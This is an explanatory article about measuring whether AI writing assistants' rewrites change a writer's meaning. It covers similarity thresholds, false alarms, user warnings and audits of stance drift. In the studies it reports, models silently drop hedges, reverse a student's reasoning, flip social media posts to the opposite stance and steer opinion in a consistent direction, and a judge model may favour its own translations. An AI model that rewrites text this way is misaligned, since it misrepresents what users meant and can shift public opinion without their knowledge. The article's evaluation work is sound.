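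Real model output can also be difficult to check automatically. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) used an entailment model to check claims that language models had extracted from longer texts. The entailment model's verdicts differed from the researchers' labels on 32 of 80 claims in one set-up and 12 in another, compared with five for a prompted language model.

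Failing a planted-change test is therefore stronger evidence against a measure than passing one is in its favor. If a measure scores "should" above a faithful paraphrase of "must" when nothing else has changed, there is little reason to trust it to catch that change in a real email. A pass shows only that the measure can detect the change under the test's conditions, and He et al. warn that a metric could pass all their tests and still have blind spots.

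A developer can narrow the gap by deliberately changing the meaning of some rewrites produced by the assistant that the flag will check. People would first confirm that each rewrite is faithful, since unplanned changes can be common, as they were in Kaliutau's audit. The developer would then alter one commitment in some rewrites and several in others, and keep the unaltered versions to count false alarms.

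## Turning a score into a warning

To turn a score into a flag, a developer chooses a threshold and flags every rewrite that scores below it. Three rates describe how well this works:

- The detection rate is the share of altered rewrites that get a flag. The others are misses.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of faithful rewrites that get a flag.
- Precision is the share of flags that fall on altered rewrites.

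Raising the threshold catches more rewrites that change the meaning, but it usually also causes more false alarms on rewrites that preserve it. How many more depends on how much the two groups' scores overlap.

The scores of altered and faithful rewrites can overlap almost completely. The software that Frias audited flagged only cosine similarities below 0.60, and it approved every altered instruction in his test. The altered instructions scored between 0.832 and almost 1, and the 15 faithful ones scored between 0.869 and 0.993. The threshold was clearly too low, but no other threshold would have helped much. Even when Frias chose the best threshold knowing which texts were altered, its balanced accuracy was 57% on one set of texts and 55% on the other, compared with 50% for guessing.

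### A good correlation and a poor flag

A correlation with human ratings covers the whole range of quality, while a flag depends only on the rewrites near the threshold. Here are ten invented rewrites in three groups, with the same rating and score for every rewrite in a group:

| Group | Rewrites | Human rating | Metric's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong subject | 2 | 1 | 0.10 |
| One hedge or condition changed | 4 | 3 | 0.90 |
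| Faithful | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |

The Pearson correlation between ratings and scores is 0.80, which would look excellent in most published comparisons, but it comes mainly from the two rewrites on the wrong subject. A threshold of 0.5 catches those two and misses the other four altered rewrites. Any threshold above 0.90 catches all six but also flags every faithful rewrite.

Haznitrama and Oh (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, found a similar problem with real translations. They had a judge model check translated film dialogue against yes-or-no criteria for meaning, tone and social fit, then compared the results with four translation metrics. The metrics correlated much more strongly with the judge's results when ten translation systems were pooled than within the strongest systems, because the weak systems made gross errors that any metric could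 detect.

For one strong system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62 to 70% of the translations in the lowest-scoring quarter met at least nine tenths of the criteria, depending on the metric. Flagging that quarter would therefore have produced mostly false alarms. In the highest-scoring quarter, 10 to 12% met no more than six tenths of the criteria. Part of the mismatch is unsurprising, since the criteria cover politeness and naturalness, which the metrics weren't built to measure. Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged the translations and may have been generous to its own. Still, flagging a good writing assistant's rewrites would pose much the same problem, because few contain gross errors and many are acceptable.

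### When most rewrites are faithful

Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all rewrites that really are altered. Suppose an assistant produces 10,000 rewrites, of which 5% are altered. That makes 500 altered rewrites and 9,500 faithful ones. The base rate is invented, as are the first two flags in this table:

| Flag | Correct warnings | False alarms | All warnings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
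| Catches 80%, with 10% false alarms | 400 | 950 | 1,350 | 30% |
| Catches 80%, with 1% false alarms | 400 | 95 | 495 | 81% |
| Catches 100%, with 8 false alarms in 77 | 500 | 987 | 1,487 | 34% |

The first flag would warn a user on about one in seven rewrites, and more than two thirds of those warnings would be wrong.

The last row uses GLM's results with the checklist in Kaliutau's audit, where the false alarms were passages with only a heading added. GLM approved no altered passage, but at these rates only a third of its warnings would be right. Seventy-seven passages is a small sample, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 19%, which would make between about a half and a fifth of the warnings right. An added heading is also an unusual change, so the rate for ordinary faithful rewrites could be quite different.

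In general, if b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate:

precision = bd / [bd + (1 − b)f]

When altered rewrites are rare (small b), the false-alarm rate f affects precision far more than the detection rate d. Catching every altered rewrite would raise the first flag's precision only from 30% to 34%. Cutting its false-alarm rate to 1% would raise precision to 81%, even if it still missed a fifth of the altered rewrites.

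This problem is often hard to see in test sets because they contain so many altered rewrites. The first flag has a precision of 89% if half the rewrites are altered, but only 7% if 1% are. A developer who reports precision from a test set therefore needs to recalculate it with the base rate for the assistant in use.

### Thresholds based on human judgement

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) showed early on how much can depend on a loose threshold. It studied attacks that swap words for near-synonyms until a text classifier's label changes, for example from positive to negative for a review. An attack succeeds only if the text still means the same, and the attacks used similarity thresholds to enforce that.

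Morris and his colleagues asked people how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and collected ten answers for each text. They proposed a minimum average of 4. Texts from one well-known attack, TextFooler, averaged 3.28, and texts from another averaged 2.70. In one case, TextFooler changed a film's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

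They then used human ratings to choose stricter thresholds. They raised the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9. For whole sentences, they generated texts at five thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99, collected ratings for 100 texts at each, and chose 0.98, where people on average agreed that the meaning was intact. TextFooler's success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%, depending on the dataset. Most of its apparent successes had depended on thresholds that allowed changes of meaning.

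The 0.98 threshold doesn't carry over to writing assistants. Morris and colleagues chose it for texts with a few swapped words, after the stricter word threshold had already removed many bad swaps. Of the eight tools that Wang and Spitz measured with Sentence-BERT, only Grammarly had an average similarity above 0.98, so this threshold would probably flag most rewrites from the other seven. Also, some individual texts can be rated well below 4 even when the average rating is 4.

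The method of basing a threshold on human ratings has held up better than the specific number, but its results depend on what people are asked to rate. Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call two texts "similar" if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ. A threshold based on such ratings would let through near-copies like D.

### Different encoders, different thresholds

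Encoders give scores in different narrow ranges, so the same threshold can be strict with one and lax with another. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared six encoders on 1,379 sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. A threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of the pairs with one encoder and 84.5% with another. People had also rated 73% of the pairs accepted with the first encoder at 0.8 or higher, compared with 29% of those accepted with the second.

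Tacheny's solution is to convert each encoder's cosine s into an estimate of the human rating. The simplest conversion he tried is an S-shaped curve:

g(s) = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

He fitted a and b separately for each encoder, using 5,749 other rated pairs. After conversion, a threshold of 0.8 worked about equally well for all six encoders, and people had rated 80 to 85% of the accepted pairs at 0.8 or higher. The conversion makes it easier to replace one encoder with another. Like the rescaling of BERTScore, though, it doesn't change the order of the scores, so a near-copy that reverses the meaning can still score above a faithful rewrite.

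The converted scores also depend on the ratings they are based on. On two datasets where people had rated relatedness under different guidelines, the same curves gave scores that were too low for every encoder. Tacheny suspects the guidelines caused this, though the sentences differed too. For the flag, a developer would need ratings of whether the rewrite changed anything the user didn't ask to change.

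### Different instructions, different thresholds

Fixing the grammar should leave most words unchanged, while making an email formal may replace nearly all of them. Frias's results suggest that these tasks need different thresholds. For each encoder, he found the best threshold for texts close to the original wording and the best one for texts far from it. The two differed by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median of 0.26. A threshold that suits grammar corrections would therefore flag many good formal rewrites, and one that suits formal rewrites would pass almost any change to a single word.

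Separate thresholds for common instructions, such as shortening, are an obvious improvement. Longer texts may also need their own thresholds, because length affects both embedding scores and flags based on the least likely token. But five kinds of instruction and three length ranges make fifteen groups, and each group needs enough labelled rewrites to support a threshold.

Adjusting the score directly for the amount of rewording seems to take less work. Frias tried this with a formula that combined cosine similarity with the share of words in common. Its balanced accuracy was 75% on one set of instructions but 53% on a second set from a separate writing session. The faithful rewrites in the second set varied much more in how many words they kept, so the relation between wording and meaning found in the first set no longer held.

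The best threshold can also depend on the subject matter. *ASSESS* (2025) describes a measure of structural similarity between formal mathematical statements. The measure's best threshold was 0.61 on one collection and 0.38 on another, which the paper attributes to richer mathematics allowing more ways to write the same statement. The paper recommends calibrating for each domain and reporting results at a range of thresholds, which would also show how quickly false alarms increase as the flag becomes stricter.

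### Choosing a threshold on held-out rewrites

To choose a threshold, a developer can collect rewrites from the assistant that the flag will check, made with the instructions and kinds of text that its users send. Several people then read each rewrite with its source and instruction, and label it faithful or altered. The developer sets a limit on false alarms, uses one part of the collection to find the threshold that catches the most altered rewrites within that limit, and measures the three rates on the rest, which should come from different writers. Frias's formula would have looked ready for use if he had tested it only on the first set of instructions.

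Such a test needs a large sample. If 5% of rewrites change the user's meaning, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 50 that do. If the flag catches 40 of them, the estimated detection rate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. False alarms are easier to measure because faithful rewrites are common, but establishing a low rate still takes many examples. If the flag is wrongly raised on 3% of faithful rewrites, there is about a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms in a sample of 100. To rule out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence, the developer needs about 300 faithful rewrites with no false alarms.

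Planted changes can supply more altered examples, but only a random sample shows how common each kind of change is.

### Blocking a rewrite or warning the user

The right limit on false alarms depends on what happens after a low score. Let p be the probability that a rewrite is altered, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Acting on the score is worthwhile when:

pM > (1 − p)F

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should show a warning whenever p, the probability that the rewrite changed the meaning, is above 10%. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. This rule only works if p is a real probability, and a raw similarity score isn't one. Tacheny's converted scores aren't either, since they estimate an average rating.

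When a false alarm blocks a good rewrite, the user never sees it. Blocking therefore suits checks that raise very few false alarms, even if they miss many errors, such as a check for a missing link or phone number. Retrying until a rewrite's similarity score is high enough favours rewrites that barely change the wording, so a user who asked for a formal email could get one that is hardly more formal, and D would still pass.

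A warning leaves the decision to the user, so more false alarms are acceptable than if the system blocked the rewrite. But if the warning reads only "the meaning may have changed", the user has to search the whole text. At a precision of 30%, most of those searches would find nothing, and many users would probably stop looking.

General warnings seem to have little effect, even before users tire of them. In an experiment with 669 writers, *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) tested pop-up disclaimers about what AI can do to a person's writing. Writers had to acknowledge the disclaimer before editing an AI-written version of their paragraph, and again before choosing which version they preferred. Without a disclaimer, the edit rate was 23.1%, and 57.8% strictly preferred the AI's version to their own. None of the disclaimers reliably changed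 either figure.

People kept out more false information when InkSync, an experimental editor from Salesforce, attached warnings to particular edits. In *Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023), 35 people customised travel emails with suggestions from GPT-4, which the researchers had prompted to include false information about half the time. Without warnings, participants kept 23.4% of the false suggestions out of their emails. When the editor marked each suggestion that added new information and offered web searches to check it, they kept out 43.5%, so more than half still got through. Participants apparently did the task without warnings first, so practice may explain part of the gain.

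InkSync warned users that an edit contained new, unverified information, not that the edit was wrong, so a warning could be correct even when the edit was accurate. When the researchers checked 200 edits by hand, they agreed with the system's label on 97.5% of them. A rewriting tool could similarly warn that "'probably' is missing from this version". That is correct whether or not the user minds, so it is less likely to seem like a false alarm than "this version changes your meaning".

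### Highlighting the change or asking about it

Highlighting shows the user where to look, so a false alarm wastes only a few seconds. Misses are more dangerous, because the user may assume that anything not highlighted is fine.

Omissions are awkward to highlight because the rewrite contains no word to mark. Kaliutau suggests showing the original words next to the edited sentence, which would let a user see that "probably" was removed. InkSync displays inserted and deleted words in different colours, and keeps its suggestions small so that the user can accept or dismiss each one. For a rewrite like A, which shares only three words with its source, marking every difference would colour nearly the whole email. The warning would have to show only some of the differences, and could show the wrong ones.

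Highlights did poorly in a translation experiment. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to share with a neighbour. Each person judged 20 translations, half of which needed correction, first without help and then with one of four kinds of feedback:

- Highlighted errors didn't significantly improve people's decisions.
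- A short explanation of the translation's quality improved them.
- A translation back into English also improved them.
- A table of questions, with answers from the original and from the back-translation, improved them more than highlights or explanations did.

People with the tables also reported the least mental effort. Highlights and explanations made people change their minds more often, including from a right decision to a wrong one. Different models produced the feedback, so differences in their accuracy may explain some of the gap. More importantly, these participants couldn't read the highlighted words. Someone who sees "both" replaced by "one" in their own email can read both words, so highlights may work better for rewriting.

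The assistant could use the tables to ask the user about a rewrite. For C, it could ask, "Must both safety tests finish before the launch, or is one enough?" Of these responses, only asking can recover an intended meaning that the source didn't express clearly. It also works when the score is uncertain, because the user decides whether the meaning is right. Its main drawback is that it interrupts the user, so a developer might reserve questions for changes to conditions, numbers and recommendations, and use highlights for the rest. The question has to be specific, since a button that only asks the user to accept the rewrite would resemble the disclaimers that writers acknowledged without changing what they did.

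## Measuring what assistants do to people's texts

Two research teams used sentence embeddings to compare people's texts with AI models' rewrites of them. One team found high similarity and concluded that rewriting keeps the core content, while the other found large shifts and concluded that it changes what the writer meant. The embeddings alone don't support either conclusion.

### High similarity as a sign of preserved meaning

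*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) examined whether AI editing makes people's writing more alike. The researchers had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 70B rewrite stories, news articles, research abstracts, student essays, Facebook posts and speeches from the US Congress. Their twelve instructions included rephrasing a text, making it more concise and polishing it without changing its meaning. To check that the rewrites preserved the content, they measured the cosine similarity between each original and its rewrite, and 87% of the scores were above 0.95.

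Cosine scores from many encoders bunch near the top of the scale, so this figure means little by itself.

In *Secret Keepers*, an earlier study by the same group, Sourati, Ozcan and colleagues (2024) found that 75% of scores were above 0.94, with a median of 0.97 when the models had to fix syntax and grammar and 0.96 when they had to rephrase. Such high scores can hide changes in meaning. In one of the originals, a student writes that it has been raining "for the past 10 days" and adds, "I guess that has a lot to do with everyone's attitudes". The grammar version has "the past few days" and "I believe this weather has had a significant impact", which makes the number vague and turns a guess into a belief. The rephrased version leaves out the ten days.

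For the later study, four of the authors read 20 random pairs of originals and rewrites and rated them from 1 to 3. The average was 2.97, which is good evidence that the models rarely told a different story. It is weaker evidence about commitments, because the top rating allowed "minor differences", and a reader could reasonably count a change from "I guess" to "I believe" as one. The pairs also came from a Reddit forum for fiction, where a narrator's certainty matters less than the writer's does in a work email. Even if none of the 20 pairs had a serious change, the true rate of serious changes could plausibly be as high as 14%.

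Another part of the study suggests that a text's message may change even when similarity is high. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the party of 710 members of Congress from their speeches, then ran the classifiers on the rewrites. The classifiers labelled more of the rewritten speeches as Democratic, including many by Republicans, and the effect was large. Yet Sourati and colleagues had found in 2024 that speeches from Congress had the highest similarity scores of all their collections. Party classifiers respond to vocabulary as well as positions, so a speech could look more Democratic without any change in its position. Still, rewriting can evidently shift texts in a consistent direction while their similarity scores stay high.

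### Large shifts as a sign of changed meaning

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 essays in which university students argued for or against self-driving cars. The students wrote them in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. An expert commented on each draft and the student then revised it, so the collection records what the students themselves chose to change. The researchers gave the same drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with and without the expert's comments.

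Abdulhai and colleagues embedded all the drafts and revisions and plotted them in two dimensions, using the directions in which the embeddings varied most. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way, in many different directions. The models' revisions moved them much further and mostly the same way, into a region that contained no human essay. The researchers concluded that the models change meaning even when told only to make minimal edits or improve the grammar.

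The human revisions are the study's main strength because they show that not every revision moves an essay this far. But they don't show what changed in the essays the model revised. Encoders mix style with meaning, so a model that gave all 86 essays the same polished style would also move them together, even if it kept every student's conclusion. That would explain the empty region equally well, since none of the students writes like GPT-5 mini.

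The size of the shift also depends on the instruction. The full "minimal" instruction was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which most people would take as permission to rewrite everything. With one encoder, it produced shifts of 0.23 to 0.35, about as large as those from an instruction to expand the essay (0.20 to 0.38). When the models revised for grammar without the expert's comments, the shifts were only 0.04 for Gemini and 0.05 for GPT-5 mini.

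Measured with a second encoder, the shifts from grammar correction roughly tripled when the expert's comments were added, from 0.012 to 0.033 for Gemini and from 0.013 to 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. Some of those comments were about claims and evidence, so the models may have been following them. The embeddings therefore give much less reason to worry about plain grammar correction than about full rewriting.

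### Word counts and changed conclusions

Abdulhai and colleagues also compared how often each word occurs before and after revision, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the word frequencies of the two texts and M is their average, then:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(w) log[P(w)/M(w)] + ½ Σ Q(w) log[Q(w)/M(w)]

The result is 0 if both texts use the same words equally often, and it rises the more their word use differs. Most of the students' revisions scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku's general revisions averaged 0.48. The three models averaged 0.57 to 0.62 when given the "minimal" instruction and the expert's comments.

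These figures confirm that the models replaced far more words than the students did, but they don't measure whether the meaning changed. The divergence from the launch email (with base-2 logarithms) is 0.79 for rewrite A, which is faithful, and 0.20 for rewrite D, which reverses the advice.

Counts of specific kinds of words are more informative. Under the "minimal" instruction, the models cut pronouns by 31 to 56%, while the students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. The models probably removed some phrases like "I think", but the count doesn't show which pronouns they cut.

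The clearest evidence of changed meaning comes from reading the essays. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars, so "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku, asked to edit for grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and that America is not ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently. The edit drops "perhaps", adds a condition and reverses the student's reason, so the reason no longer supports the conclusion.

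An instruction to fix grammar could not justify that edit. But Abdulhai and colleagues chose the example to illustrate the problem, and they say such changes are frequent but give examples instead of a count. A judge model could count the changes quickly. However, Kaliutau found that judges approve altered sentences more often when the surrounding prose has changed too, as it has in most of these essays, so people would need to read at least a random sample.

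### The trial with 100 writers

The study's 68.9% rise in neutral essays comes from a separate experiment in which people wrote new essays. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 Americans to answer "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly gave 55 access to GPT-4o mini, and the other 45 wrote without it. A judge model then labelled each essay as for, against or neutral.

The figure is a relative increase, so it could mean a rise from 30% of essays to about 51%. It compares people without access to the model with those who let it write much of their essay. Access was assigned at random, but writers chose how much to use the model. Of the 55 people with access, 28 used it lightly or not at all to generate text. People without a strong opinion may have been more willing to let the model write for them, in which case some of their essays would have been neutral anyway. Comparing all 55 with the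 45 people who had no access would avoid this problem.

The heavy users said their essays were less in their own voice, which fits the researchers' concern. But most of them had no finished text for the model to preserve, so the trial is evidence about having a model write an essay, and only indirect evidence about having it polish one.

### Measuring movement on one question

A more targeted approach is to measure whether rewriting moves one attribute, such as stance, up or down. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) did this for 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control, feminism and nuclear energy, in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. They asked nine models from five families to improve people's Twitter posts or turn one-sentence arguments into posts, and told every model to keep "the user's voice and meaning". They tried three wordings of each request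 and generated five versions for each wording.

To score stance, they built five classifiers for each topic, each using a different encoder. A classifier averages the embeddings of human texts in favour to get a reference point f, and those of texts against to get a reference point a. For a new text with embedding e, the score is:

x = exp(cos(e, f)/τ) / [exp(cos(e, f)/τ) + exp(cos(e, a)/τ)]

A score near 1 means "in favour" and a score near 0 means "against". The formula uses only the difference between the two cosines, and the constant τ controls how much it magnifies small differences, so a small movement in the embedding can visibly change the score. For example, when τ is 0.02, a post with cosines of 0.62 with f and 0.60 with a scores 0.73. If rewriting changes the cosines to 0.63 and 0.59, the score rises to 0.88.

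The final score is a weighted average of the five classifiers' scores, with more weight for the more accurate classifiers. The movement is the rewrite's score minus the original's. Tsirtsis and colleagues estimated the average movement for each model and topic, accounting for several rewrites coming from the same post.

Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, shifted the stance of the Twitter posts significantly on all six topics in that collection, towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism. Results for the other models were mostly similar, though a few showed no significant shift on some topics. According to the University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation*, the models moved texts in favour of gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and against atheism and the death penalty.

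In one example, the writer of a post supposes that trying to improve the world for everyone "makes me ugly", and adds a feminist hashtag. In Llama 3.1 8B's version, the writer is proud to stand up for equality and "unapologetically beautiful". The model kept the writer's stance but turned a weary joke into a declaration, and the score rose from 0.70 to 0.97.

The views the models expressed directly correlated moderately (0.41) with the way they moved people's posts. On atheism, for example, the models expressed favourable views but tended to move posts against it. An audit therefore has to examine actual rewrites, because asking the models for their opinions wouldn't have predicted all of these shifts.

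### Why an average can reveal what similarity hides

Similarity scores measure how much a rewrite changes a text, but not in which direction. Suppose one assistant shifts the stance of two posts by 0.1 towards "in favour" and two by 0.1 towards "against", while another shifts all four by 0.1 towards "in favour". If their other changes are the same size, both assistants could get the same average similarity score, even though the average shift in stance is 0 for the first and 0.1 for the second.

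When scores record the direction of each change, random changes tend to cancel out in the average, so a large sample can reveal a small, consistent drift. Suppose rewriting a post shifts its stance score randomly with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the assistant adds an average drift of 0.03. Over 400 independent posts, the standard error of the average is 0.15/√400, or 0.0075, so the drift is four standard errors from zero and easy to detect.

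The same drift is almost useless for flagging a single rewrite. Assuming the random variation follows a bell curve, a random rewrite from the drifting assistant would score higher than one from an assistant with no drift only about 56% of the time.

The drift may not involve identifiable errors. Each post might become very slightly more favourable, in a way its writer would accept, and only the pattern across thousands of posts would be objectionable. Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated the possible effect on a network of about 80,000 Twitter users, 60% of whom edited their posts about abortion with Gemma. The average opinion eventually shifted by up to 8.9 times the bias from a single round of editing. The simulated users adjust their opinions by a fixed formula, so the multiplier may not hold for real people.

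### Rewrites that changed sides

The same data also contain changes that would matter to an individual user. The main analysis left out rewrites that crossed from one side to the other, on the grounds that a user would be unlikely to post them. Tsirtsis and colleagues report how often they occurred. The table gives the percentages for Gemma 3 12B and for GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the study:

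| Topic | Gemma, against to in favour | Gemma, in favour to against | Luna, against to in favour | Luna, in favour to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8 | 0.4 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7 | 6.4 | 14.9 | 0.6 |
| Gun control | 31.6 | 0.2 | 20.8 | 0.6 |
| Death penalty | 0.3 | 21.8 | 1.6 | 11.2 |
| Atheism | 1.3 | 19.3 | 3.6 | 1.5 |

Some of these changes are obvious. One post mocks the United Nations for finding cracked summer ice "SO ALARMING" and ends with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. The model Ministral 3 8B took the sarcasm literally, wrote about new research on thinning ice and replaced the hashtag with one for climate action. A metric should flag that rewrite.

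The percentages can't be read as error rates because the classifiers make mistakes. They labelled 82% to 93% of the human texts correctly, depending on the topic, and did worst on feminism. The researchers used only originals that the classifiers had labelled correctly, but the classifiers could still mislabel the rewrites. Random mistakes would be unlikely to produce 61% in one direction and 0.4% in the other, but a systematic mistake could, for example if the classifiers tended to label any polite post about feminism as supportive.

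### Checking for artefacts

A systematic mistake would also affect the average drift, and a larger sample wouldn't remove it. Among other precautions, Tsirtsis and colleagues combined five encoders to reduce the influence of any one encoder's quirks, though all five classifiers for a topic learned from the same labelled texts.

They also tested whether the classifiers depended on the format of the text. Both of their collections include texts about abortion, so they built classifiers from the single-sentence arguments and ran them on the Twitter posts, then did the reverse. Accuracy was 84% and 83%, close to the 88% and 84% for classifiers built from the same kind of text they were tested on.

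In a further test, they added one of seven ideological positions to Gemma's instructions, ranging from strong support for conservative views to strong support for liberal ones. As expected, the measured drift in favour of abortion weakened as the instruction became more conservative, and eventually reversed.

This is good evidence that the scores respond to real differences in stance, but it doesn't show that a rewrite that preserved the stance would score zero. If the classifiers scored polished prose 0.03 further towards "in favour", the measured drift would still vary with the ideological instruction, but a rewrite that preserved the stance would score 0.03. The accuracy figures don't rule this out, since they cover only texts written by people. Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers may be inaccurate and recommend involving human participants.

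Posts polished by human editors would help to show how much movement to expect from polishing alone. If the editors' versions also moved by 0.03, polishing would explain the movement in the models' versions. If the editors' versions barely moved, the models would be the more likely cause.

### Edits that can be undone

For some tasks, the original document can serve as an answer key. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) introduces a benchmark built from edits that can be exactly reversed. In one task, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by expense type. In a new session, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original.

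The benchmark covers 52 fields of work, including programming, music notation, recipes and fiction. Each run consists of ten such round trips, or 20 edits, and the errors accumulate.

Laban and colleagues wrote a separate comparison program for each field. The recipe program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips and compares them, weighting them 40%, 40% and 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but changing 200 g to 0.2 kg doesn't. General-purpose measures were a poor substitute for these programs. Even the scores from a judge model, GPT-5.4, had a correlation of at most 0.5 with the specialised scores.

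These are the results for three of the strongest of the 19 models. A serious failure is a fall of at least 10 points in one round trip:

| Model | Average score after 2 edits | Average score after 20 edits | Runs with a serious failure by edit 2 | Runs with a serious failure by edit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 6.5% | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 13.7% | 49.7% |
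| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 13.9% | 55.2% |

The three models lost about a quarter of the content on average over 20 edits. Serious failures in a few round trips caused about 80% of the losses, while most round trips did little damage. The average score after two edits would be the same if every document had lost about 5%, but the risk to a user would be very different. Similarly, an average stance drift of 0.03 could come from small shifts in every post or from 3% of posts switching sides completely.

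Models are also improving quickly on this test. After 20 edits, GPT-4o scored 14.7, while GPT-5.4, released about 16 months after the tested version of GPT-4o, scored 71.5.

The method works only for edits with a definite reverse. "Make this more formal" has none, because many casual emails could lead to the same formal one. A model turning rewrite A back into casual English might write "Let's hold off until both safety tests are done", a reasonable reconstruction that wouldn't match the source.

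The final comparison also can't show whether an intermediate version was acceptable. If a model wrongly changed "both" to "one" in the first edit and guessed "both" when reversing it, the document would score perfectly, although a user would have seen the wrong condition after the first edit. A model that ignored both instructions would also score perfectly, so the researchers checked separately that the models attempted the edits. The benchmark is therefore best suited to testing whether an assistant keeps facts and structure through complicated edits. It is of little use for testing whether hedges or stance are preserved, because the comparison programs mostly weren't built to measure them.

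### Designing an audit

An audit of a writing assistant needs a human-edited comparison, an attribute chosen in advance and a sample of rewrites for people to read.

For the comparison, human editors should receive the same texts and instructions as the assistant. If s is the score for the chosen attribute, the assistant's drift relative to the editors over N texts is:

drift = (1/N) Σᵢ [s(assistant's rewriteᵢ) − s(human editᵢ)]

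Any effect of ordinary polishing on the scorer appears in both terms and largely cancels. The students' revisions in the essay study came close to this, but they were revising their arguments in response to an expert's comments. For a grammar instruction, the right comparison is a copy-editor's correction of the same draft. Editors can have their own slant, so using several is better.

Choosing the attribute in advance prevents researchers from searching many attributes for one that happened to change. For the launch email, certainty would be a useful attribute, and the audit would measure whether rewrites sound more or less certain than the human edits. The audit should include both tentative and firm source texts and report results for each group separately, because an assistant that made tentative texts firmer and firm texts more tentative could have an average drift of zero.

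*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, the study that tested pop-up disclaimers, is a good example of how to use human readers. In its main experiment, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political issues, then edited an AI version until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs on 29 attributes without knowing which ones involved AI. Because the study measures readers' perceptions, it avoids the problem of classifiers misreading polished prose.

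With AI, the writers seemed more confident by an average of 7.8 points out of 100. The increase was 18.3 points for writers whose own paragraphs were at the 10th percentile for perceived confidence, and 2.6 points for those at the 90th. Some of that gap may be regression to the mean, since an unusually low first rating tends to be followed by a higher one. Still, the gap suggests that AI changes the tone of tentative writers' text the most.

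Those figures include paragraphs that the AI wrote from only a rating or a list of bullet points. When it had the writer's full paragraph, the average change across 20 attributes was smaller, at 6.0 points when it was asked to "improve" the text and 4.8 when asked to "rewrite" it. In a follow-up with 769 new writers, adding an instruction to preserve the writer's stance didn't significantly reduce the AI's tendency to make opinions seem more extreme, so developers can't assume that such an instruction works without measuring its effect.

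Average ratings still don't identify which rewrites went wrong, so people also need to compare individual rewrites with their sources. They should check a random sample to estimate how often the assistant changes the meaning. They should also check the rewrites whose scores changed most, which are more likely to contain serious errors, but keep these out of the estimate because they would inflate it. For each pair, they should answer specific questions, such as whether the advice, its conditions and its certainty are the same. If they only rated overall similarity, they wouldn't have to decide whether changing "10 days" to "a few days" mattered.
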